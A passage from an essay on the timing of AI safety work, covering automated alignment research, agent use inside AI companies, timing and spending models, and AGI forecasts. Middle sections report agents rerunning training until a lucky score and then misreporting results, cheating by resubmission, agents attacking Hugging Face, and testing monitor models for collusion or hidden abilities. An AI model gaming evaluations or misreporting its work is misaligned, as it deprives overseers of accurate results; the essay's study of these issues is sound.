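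For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

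Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was not direct, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for each fault. A more senior group with more time might also have done better. But someone deciding whether to spend her own week on such a search has to consider the agents' ability to test and revise. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding GPUs, and one researcher working a full eight hours cost $1,200.

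Human guidance added little. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Another trial was closer to how companies would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. This is encouraging for plans in which each AI helps to align a stronger successor, though the audit covered only those ten faults.

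The agents worked on faults that people had already named and built tests for, which they would not have on many safety problems. If a fault is new or very rare, there is no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. Each attempt at a fix would then take far longer than 30 minutes to test, and progress on alignment could fall behind progress on capabilities.

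In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues obtained a similar result on another problem with a clear measure of success. Their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The team presents this as a remedy for alignment having many more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

### AI systems on open-ended research

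Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the kind it was built to handle. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

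The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, with human help on only one software bug. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When asked beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' main weakness was their judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents discarded these hypotheses after tests too small to show whether they were right. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the humans later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.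 A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a later evaluation with a more objective measure. The research group Epoch AI had agents try to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 GPU-hours for each model, and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting known methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none.

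Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and then gave a misleading account of the results. Epoch's staff had to check every claim, which used up some of the human time that the agents were supposed to save. A decision about how long to wait should account for the time people spend checking AI research, because better tools may not shorten it.

Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its result. This suggests that part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, not just having it. Owen and Bye nonetheless describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after both experiments, and Zvi Mowshowitz was already discussing them in *AI #195* by 19 November.

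### AI systems inside the companies

Daily use at AI companies falls between these experiments, since staff can give agents the parts of a project that agents do well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

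In a later update, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours succeeded 13% of the time in March and 35% in October. Their success rate also varied by type of work. Working alone, they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. So even within engineering, a researcher can't assume that one doubling time fits every task.

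OpenAI's staff evidently find coding agents valuable. In a survey, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. In a separate question about giving up team members instead, the median was 40%. These are opinions, but they come from people who use the agents every day.

Anthropic's public statements show how hard it is to reduce all this to one figure for the speed of research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI help doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached this threshold and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. On 9 November, it reached the same conclusion about the newer Mythos 5.2 but called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors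 in a filing the next day that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner notes that the two November statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast of where the company's research is heading. The forecast matters more to someone choosing when to start a project, but it is less certain because it depends on models that nobody has tested yet.

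### Which projects to postpone

In these experiments, agents were much better at building and running things than at deciding what to build. This supports postponing projects that consist mostly of engineering and spending the time on work that agents do badly. For example, a researcher who wants to repeat a known experiment on fifty models could write a detailed plan now, work on other questions, and give the plan to agents in a year.

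The order of work matters within a project too. Suppose half of a 60-month project is programming that speeds up with D = 12, and the other half is thinking and discussion that takes 30 months whenever she does it. She finishes after 47.4 months if she does the programming first, but after 34.6 if she leaves it until last. Few real projects can be divided this cleanly, because researchers often discover what they should be asking only when they build a first version and see it fail, so some of the programming has to come early.

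Postponing suits long projects much better than short ones. With upgrades and D = 12, a six-month postponement delays the completion of a 60-month project by only 1.5 months, but it delays a 12-month project by 3.8 months and a three-month project by 5.2. In the last case, the researcher saves about three weeks of work but finishes about five months later, so she might as well start now.

Projects can also look like engineering when most of their time goes into waiting for results. If a team wants to know how an AI's behaviour changes over a year of use, better programming tools will shorten the preparation but not the year of observation. Such a project should start early even if future AI agents could write all its software in an afternoon. Work that prepares data or software for later AI researchers should also start early, because its value depends on being ready when those researchers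 need it.

Some engineering is urgent because the danger it addresses already exists. OpenAI has some of the world's most capable research agents, yet the human effort it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth picked up after July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A company in that position needs better monitoring of the agents it is running today. Building that monitoring next year would take less work, but it would come too late for those agents.

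Research tools may stop improving. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation for physicists who use computer models and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Kennedy similarly argued, in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, that voyagers should plan on the known rate of growth and not delay in the hope of a breakthrough.

A researcher can check how much she would lose by waiting if the trend failed. If tools double in speed over the first year and then stop improving, she finishes the same 60-month task in 33.3 months by starting now, or in 42 months by waiting a year. Waiting then delays the finish by 8.7 months, compared with 3.5 if the trend continues, and saves her only 3.3 months of work.

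## Early work that later workers build on

Early work can be worth far more than its direct result if it makes later work more productive. In the rough test, this extra value is B. In his Global Priorities Project essay, Ord gives four reasons to do some work early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

### Direction, skills, people and money

Course setting means working out which direction an effort should take and turning it that way. Ord's example is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. If the movement were training specialists in one existential risk when it needed generalists, each year of delay in changing course would add more people with the wrong training.

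Suppose a funder plans to spend $10 million a year for ten years, and a review would show that another programme does twice as much good per dollar. If the review ends after one year, the funder can move the remaining nine years of spending to the better programme, but if it ends after eight years, only two years of spending remain. Early reviewers know less about the danger than later ones would, but the funder can repeat the review later and change course again.

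Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean gaining abilities that last and need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. A student who takes a degree at the start of her career has more years to use it. Organisations can also improve themselves, and Ord thinks it is particularly important that they reduce their risk of collapse.

The benefit of building an ability depends on how long it stays useful. If a year of study makes a researcher 10% more productive, she needs ten years of work to make up for the year she spent. If AI takes over her work after five years, she ends up half a year behind.

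Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money can grow through investment, or faster for a few years through fundraising. Ord's main example is movement building, because new members can recruit others. He thinks an extra hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

That estimate depends on a long horizon. Ord was thinking of a danger 25 to 35 years away. If the effect of an early hour grows at the same rate as the movement, a hundredfold return over that time requires growth of 14% to 20% a year, which fits the double-digit rates he considers possible. At 20% a year, an hour of early work leads to only two and a half hours of work after five years. Growth also slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

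Ord warns that a movement can grow too quickly. Rapid growth may change its core values, make good ideas harder to pick out or make collapse more likely. Suppose a recruitment drive would triple a movement's final size but cut its chance of surviving from 90% to 25%. Its expected size would then fall by a sixth.

Ord thinks work on growth or better direction now could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He suggests that career advice might change over the decades, from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Someone who expects the danger within five years has little time for the earlier stages, and those stages reduce the risk only if people eventually do the technical or political work.

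### When early research helps indirectly

Ord makes an exception for some early object-level work, meaning work directly on a specific risk. Such research can help with course setting by showing whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. It can also make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join, and they may contribute far more labour than went into the first papers. A movement with only abstract arguments may also struggle to raise money or keep its members.

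In all these cases, the research is valuable for its effect on later work, even if its own results turn out to be useless. A researcher who wants to learn whether a danger is real should therefore pick the experiment most likely to change people's minds, even if another would contribute more to a solution.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Serial depth is the number of steps in a project that people must do one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Ord thinks deep research may have a similar structure. If it does, a large group that starts late will face steeply diminishing returns.

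He is less certain of this reason than of the others. He doesn't know how many years ahead such research would have to start, and the examples he has seen in the business literature involve a couple of years at most. Starting early also makes researchers more likely to work on the wrong problem.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI considers much longer sequences of work. He imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help.

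Soares gives an example in which alignment requires 25 years of work that must be done in sequence and 900 years of work that can be done in parallel. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers who start now have one year to spare. If they bring AGI two years closer, they will fail, even if doing so lets them complete all the parallel work. Soares uses the example against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment even more.

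The numbers are invented, but Soares expects serial time to be scarce. He thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel, whereas theory may need a new generation of researchers to learn the old concepts and then replace them with new ones. He believes this happened in mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

A commenter objected that theoretical work is almost uniquely serial, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to do it in principle.

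Soares's example also assumes that success requires the 25-year pieces. One reader suggested that a less rigorous approach to alignment might be enough for AI of roughly human ability, which could then help align more capable systems. That would replace one long sequence of work with several short ones, but each would still have to finish before the next AI system arrived.

Whichever view is right, a researcher deciding when to start should estimate the longest chain of steps as well as the total amount of work. In Soares's example, hiring 1,000 people for the final year would provide enough person-years but still leave the problem unsolved.

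### Whether human and AI research add or multiply

The value of early human research also depends on how it combines with AI labour. Some people say that AI safety work done now matters little because most of the work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do much of the research and the danger is close. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) argues that this view assumes an additive model, in which alignment requires a certain amount of research, people do some of it, AI does more, and only the total counts.

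In his multiplicative model, people become managers of AI systems that do the research. The managers choose the questions and judge the answers, so the better they understand the subject, the more they can get out of the AI.

Suppose people contribute 10 units of research and AI contributes 100. In the additive model, one more human unit raises the total from 110 to 111, a gain of less than 1%. In the multiplicative model, it raises output from 1,000 to 1,100, a gain of 10%. If the multiplicative model is right, researchers who build up expertise before crunch time will make later AI labour more useful.

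One commenter's experience fits the multiplicative model. The commenter gets value from language models only on questions they can almost answer already, because they can then recognise the convincing wrong answers that often come first. They suspect that AI multiplies competence, and that some users have negative competence, which AI would make worse.

Another commenter doubted that supervising AI the way a professor supervises graduate students would remain the bottleneck for long. A researcher who wants AI to solve a particular problem could study it herself or work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. The commenter expected oversight work to help more, because companies may be unable to use their most capable models safely without better oversight. Better oversight would also help with the problems other researchers want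 solved.

The reply was that nobody can measure whether oversight has made a more powerful model as safe as a weaker one, and that measuring this would require the scientific progress the commenter wanted to leave until later. The commenter answered that a safety team could simply ask itself whether it was equally worried about both models. That may be enough for a company to decide, but it relies on the judgement of people who understand the subject.

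The additive and multiplicative models can both be right at different times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats a research project as needing a combination of tasks, only some of which AI can do. His model is about research that makes AI more capable, but its structure could also apply to safety research. The table uses his formula and his estimate of how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61), with 10 units of human labour and 100 of AI labour.

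| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Gain from one more human unit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 43 | 8.0% |
| 80% | 99 | 2.9% |
| 91% or more | 110 | 0.9% |

When AI can do a fifth of the tasks, an extra unit of human labour is worth nearly as much as in the multiplicative model. Once AI can do about 91% of them, human and AI labour simply add together. That threshold equals AI's share of all labour, so it rises as AI labour increases. With 1,000 units of AI labour instead of 100, the additive model would apply only once AI could do 99% of the tasks.

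Tadepalli also points out that models that simply add up research effort imply, oddly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Which model fits safety research depends on how much of the work AI can do without help and whether AI produces better research when the people directing it know more. A direct test would give experts and novices the same AI agents and budget, then have graders judge the results without knowing who had directed them. If the experts' results were much better on problems with no clear score, that would support the multiplicative model.

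Evidence that early work helps later workers is mixed so far. Starting ideas from experienced researchers didn't help Chen and colleagues' agents, which suggests that expert guidance adds little on problems where progress can be scored. But agents with and without these ideas all read the same earlier research, so the comparison doesn't show whether that research helped. In a separate test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with a literature review and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

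Nearly all the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy also built on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. Past human research may therefore make AI labour more valuable even where new human advice doesn't.

Human judgement probably matters more where no test can show whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI research faces stronger pressure than human research to win reviewers' approval, so its remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. More knowledgeable reviewers would therefore be especially valuable. Automated research would also produce far more code and experiments to review, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how to extend human oversight to that volume.

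AI companies could supply better evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If AI labour became much cheaper while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers, that would suggest human labour was still the bottleneck. Companies would need to report safety research separately, because human labour could stop being the bottleneck in capabilities research before it does in safety research.

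### Making AI help useful sooner

Some early work is valuable under either model because it lets people use AI labour as soon as it becomes available. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes such preparation in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which people design a procedure and AI carries it out, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with ideas. He thought AI could already run many safety procedures in 2025 but doubted it could do research. Chen and colleagues' agents have since devised their own fixes for faults that a test can measure, though the researchers caution that this may not extend to open-ended research.

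Hobbhahn wants developers to set up pipelines in advance for work such as writing safety tests, so that a new model improves them on the day it comes out, as it would a coding tool. Language models have written simple test questions for years. The next stage is for agents to build whole simulated workplaces in which to test other agents, while people decide which dangers to test for.

The order of preparation also matters. A company that wants to use a new model to monitor a more powerful one first needs tests that show whether the new model would collude with the other and whether the new model is hiding its abilities. If the company starts writing those tests after the new model is finished, the model can't start monitoring until they are ready. One commenter, who was trying to start an organisation for automated safety research, thought setting up all the necessary software could take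 more than two years.

Hobbhahn suggests that researchers prepare for research automation by writing down many well-specified projects for future agents. As projects become easier to carry out, clear questions become the scarcer input. A project description might state the hypothesis, the models to test and the result that would count against it. He expects this to work best for research that many agents can do in parallel, and less well when each question depends on the previous answer.

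Agents also need measures of success that they can't easily game, because people won't have time to study thousands of proposals in detail. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents that worked towards a single standard test didn't find a method that held up on other tests. The researchers also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score.

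Chen and colleagues note that developers have to adapt such benchmarks for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. Someone who writes a benchmark years before any agent can use it may have to rewrite it.

Datasets can stay useful for longer than software built for a particular model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that researchers save their working notes and conversations, which show how they reached a result and could help to train AI for the same kind of work. They also suggest collecting examples of identified mistakes to train AI that helps people avoid bad decisions. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* contrasts high-quality datasets with scaffolding for a particular model, which depends more on how AI works at the time. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its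 tools and instructions, and it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical few months.

Governments can prepare by letting officials use AI. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. They recommended that governments revise or waive the rules that prevent this, arrange confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff. Permission may not be enough, since politicians often choose advisers for loyalty and may reject good advice they dislike. Officials who have checked an AI system's advice on ordinary decisions for a few years will have a better idea of when to trust it in a crisis.

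Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The preparation is meant to give safety work a head start of at least a few months, so that each AI system can help make the next one safe.

Delays of a few months in adopting new AI systems can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the amount of useful research that AI can do doubles every four months. A team that always uses the latest systems gets 1, 2 and 4 units of work in the three four-month periods of a year, or 7 in total. A team that always takes four months to adopt a new system gets 0.5, 1 and 2 units, or 3.5 in total, which is half as much. Starting four months earlier would add only 0.5 units to the first team's total.

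A short delay can also change which capability comes first. If AI that can design a dangerous virus arrives in March and AI that can reliably detect one arrives in May, the world is exposed for two months. Bringing the detection system forward by three months would remove that gap. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that people can often speed up a protective tool by themselves, while delaying a dangerous one may require many parties to agree.

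Early work probably won't bring an important use of AI forward by decades, because companies will develop most valuable products soon after they become possible. Extra effort might speed up products with an obvious market by only weeks or months. It could bring tools that few customers would pay for forward by years, so safety funders should consider those tools first.

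## Planning for a deadline nobody knows

Anyone who waits for better tools, or spends years training people, is assuming that the deadline is far enough away. For most serious risks, nobody knows the deadline. Anyone who plans backwards from the most likely date neglects the cases in which the danger comes early, and those cases deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests.

Suppose AI that could cause a catastrophe will arrive in either five years or 25, and researchers do 100 person-years of safety work every year. They will have done 500 person-years by the early date and 2,500 by the late one. With diminishing returns, an extra person-year today does more good in the early case, because less other work will have been done. If the field grows by 10% a year, the difference is larger, with totals of about 610 and 9,800 person-years. People who join the field in ten years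 can help only if the late date is the right one.

Each year of waiting also carries a risk of being too late. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, work postponed by three years has a 51% chance of still being useful. Waiting one more year is worthwhile only if it makes the work more than 25% more valuable, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the annual chance is 5%, a gain of a little over 5% is enough.

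### Work on early AI and work on late AI

In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt compares safety work to prepare for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work to prepare for it arriving in 20 to 70 years. People preparing for early AI may have to guess how it will be built and solve only some cases, while people with more time can look for a more general solution.

Cotton-Barratt assumes we know very little about how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years to solve, and the answer is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and so on). The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total work, gaining 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Adding 100 person-years to 1,000 raises the chance by about one percentage point, but adding them to 10,000 raises it by only about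 a tenth of a point. In general, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total relevant work that people will do before the deadline.

The value of work on early AI, divided by the value of work on late AI, is then

(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early).

Here p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, and n, which accounts for nearsightedness, is how relevant today's work will be when it does. The late case is on top in the last ratio because each extra unit of work is less valuable when the total is larger.

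Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI is about three times as valuable as one on late AI.

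This calculation, the direct model, leaves out any effect of today's work on later work. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, total work grows exponentially, and anything that raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. A 1% increase adds the same amount to a logarithm whether the total is 1,000 or 1,000,000, so it no longer matters how much work people will do before the deadline. What matters is how much they have done already (h), because one more person-year is a larger percentage of a small total. The ratio becomes

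(p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early).

The median estimate was that late AI had so far received three times as much work as early AI. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

The researchers disagreed widely, as the table shows. Its last two rows combine all the lowest or all the highest estimates.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
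|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (early / late) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work (early / late) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline (late / early) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work so far (late / early) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Result of the direct model | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Result of the growth model | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The results range from 0.1 to 150, but the extremes require one person to hold the most one-sided view on every question. Changing one estimate at a time and keeping the others at their medians is more informative. In the direct model, the range of probabilities then gives results from 2.6 to 26, and the range for relevance gives 1.1 to 6.6, all of which favour early AI. Only the estimates of total work can reverse the answer, with results from 0.46 to 9.9. Early and late AI break even when late AI receives about three times as much work as early AI. People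 debating this choice usually argue about when AI will come, but in this model they would learn more by estimating how much safety work others will do.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit of work were inversely proportional to the square root of total work, the tenfold difference in work would change that value by a factor of only 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable. Without diminishing returns, work on late AI would be three times as valuable.

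Cotton-Barratt concludes that neither work for early AI nor work for late AI is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one can beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He suggests separate efforts for the two cases instead of a single compromise strategy. Work for late AI should aim largely to attract more people and attention, while work for early AI has to be directly useful.

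He also suspects that too few people will choose to prepare for AI arriving early. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who prepares for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish afterwards. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste, even if the small chance of early AI makes it worthwhile.

His early period runs until 2035, and many people now think AI is much more likely to arrive by then than his respondents did. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, the direct model would give 15 and the growth model 3, so both would favour early AI. The other estimates have probably changed too, since the field is larger now, but only a big change in them would cancel out the shift in probability.

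### How quickly to spend a safety fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) studies the same problem as it applies to money. It imagines a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, which it estimates at about $4 billion. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

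Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Research and influence accumulate, but research becomes about 3% less relevant each year, and influence halves in 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Rushing is inefficient, because doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

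A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI. It uses optimal control, a method for choosing a whole path over time. Cook and Corlouer note that the search may miss the best plan. The table shows roughly what share of the fund it was best to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Easy problem | Medium | Hard |
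|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, but to save if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder with decades to spare therefore does better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough preparation, but one who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't have time to wait.

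Timing also matters more when AGI is near. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan improved the chance of success by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI forecast of 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a median forecast of 2050. These gains are relative, so a 39% improvement would raise a 20% chance to about 28%.

All these results depend on around 40 inputs. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, and sometimes only five. When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those rates are still above 3%, but far below 35%.

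A fund that saves its money also risks losing much of it every year it waits. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money reduces the chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

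The model also treats all the money as belonging to one funder. If a funder controls only part of it, her best choice depends on what the others spend, and they may respond to what she does. Suppose it would be best for the whole community to spend 12% this year, and she owns a tenth of the money. If the others spend 3% of their money whatever she does, she would have to spend 93% of hers to bring the total up to 12%. If they spend 15%, the total is already too high and she should save everything. If they cut their spending whenever she increases hers, her early grants add little to the total. So she can't assume that she should spend 12% of her own fund.

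Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their analysis is that it barely accounts for research that others would do anyway. If others do a lot of research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. This weakness is a bigger problem for people who expect AGI late, since others then have longer to contribute.

They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a six-month period shortly before AGI in which the funder knows that it is coming. Letting the funder spend 10% of the fund in that period improved the chance of success by 36%. Surprisingly, it also raised the optimal amount to spend beforehand. The exact figures aren't reliable, because this part of the model gives different answers depending on whether money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars. The main results exclude the alarm.

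### Ord's advice twelve years later

In 2014, Ord advised people to spend about a decade mainly on building the movement, improving its skills and setting its direction, and to do more research on specific risks in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024. That gives specialists sixteen years for the research if human-level AI arrives in 2040, the median date in the survey he used, but only four if it arrives in 2028. More than two of those four years have already passed.

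Some prominent forecasts from 2026 are close to the second case. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates several times that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought 2027 was more likely than not.

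Others who take the danger seriously are less sure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timeline an outlier and reports that most people even in AI safety expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

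A much longer wait is also possible. Naam challenges the short forecasts with OpenAI data in which the length of the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they leave out the messiness of real work, the short forecasts are based on the wrong data. Forecasts can also cover a wide range of dates. Cook and Corlouer noted that in October 2022, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2072.

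Ord's advice was reasonable for a wait of 25 to 35 years, but it relied too heavily on the median date. There was some chance of human-level AI well before then, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out the following year that this was a reason for more direct research in the near term. A movement that took both arguments seriously would have spent much of its effort on growth while paying some specialists from the start.

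It is too early to say how much was lost by emphasizing growth. One reader who answered the EA Forum's 2026 question about Ord's essay said their view depended largely on putting less credence in forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon than the people who dominate the discussion do. If AI still hasn't reached human level in twenty years, Ord's decade of preparation may look too short.

Forecasts now change faster than many projects can adapt. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved by more than a year in about three months, while a doctorate takes several years. Mowshowitz suggests that a good plan should work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. For a safety organisation, putting all its money into training students would fail if they do, and spending it all by the end of 2027 would fail if they don't.

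### Slowing AI down to gain time

Cook and Corlouer left out the possibility of a funder delaying AGI, because they expected funders to have little power to do so, at least if AGI was coming soon. AI companies and governments have more power to delay it, and if they slow development, the same researchers get more time before the deadline.

Extra time is most valuable when little time remains. For a field that does 100 person-years of work a year, delaying the deadline by a year adds 20% to the total work done before it if the deadline was five years away, but only 4% if it was 25 years away. The extra year adds nothing if researchers can't use it or if companies assign them to other work.

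Amodei's call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) depends on this condition. In September, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

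This is close to Hanson's argument that people can't do much about a danger until they have a concrete system to examine, except that Amodei thinks that time has come. But a pause in 2023 could still have helped with slower work that doesn't depend on capable models, such as training researchers or passing laws.

The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines how long to delay the launch of a finished system. It considers only the interests of people alive now, who may die of other causes while they wait for the medical advances that superintelligence could bring. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If safety research reduces that risk by only 1% a year (from 20% to 19.8% in the first year), waiting isn't worth it. At 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% a year it is 2.6 years. If research could remove 99% of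 the risk in a year, the best delay would fall to under ten months, because most of the risk would soon be gone. Giving weight to future generations would probably justify waiting longer.

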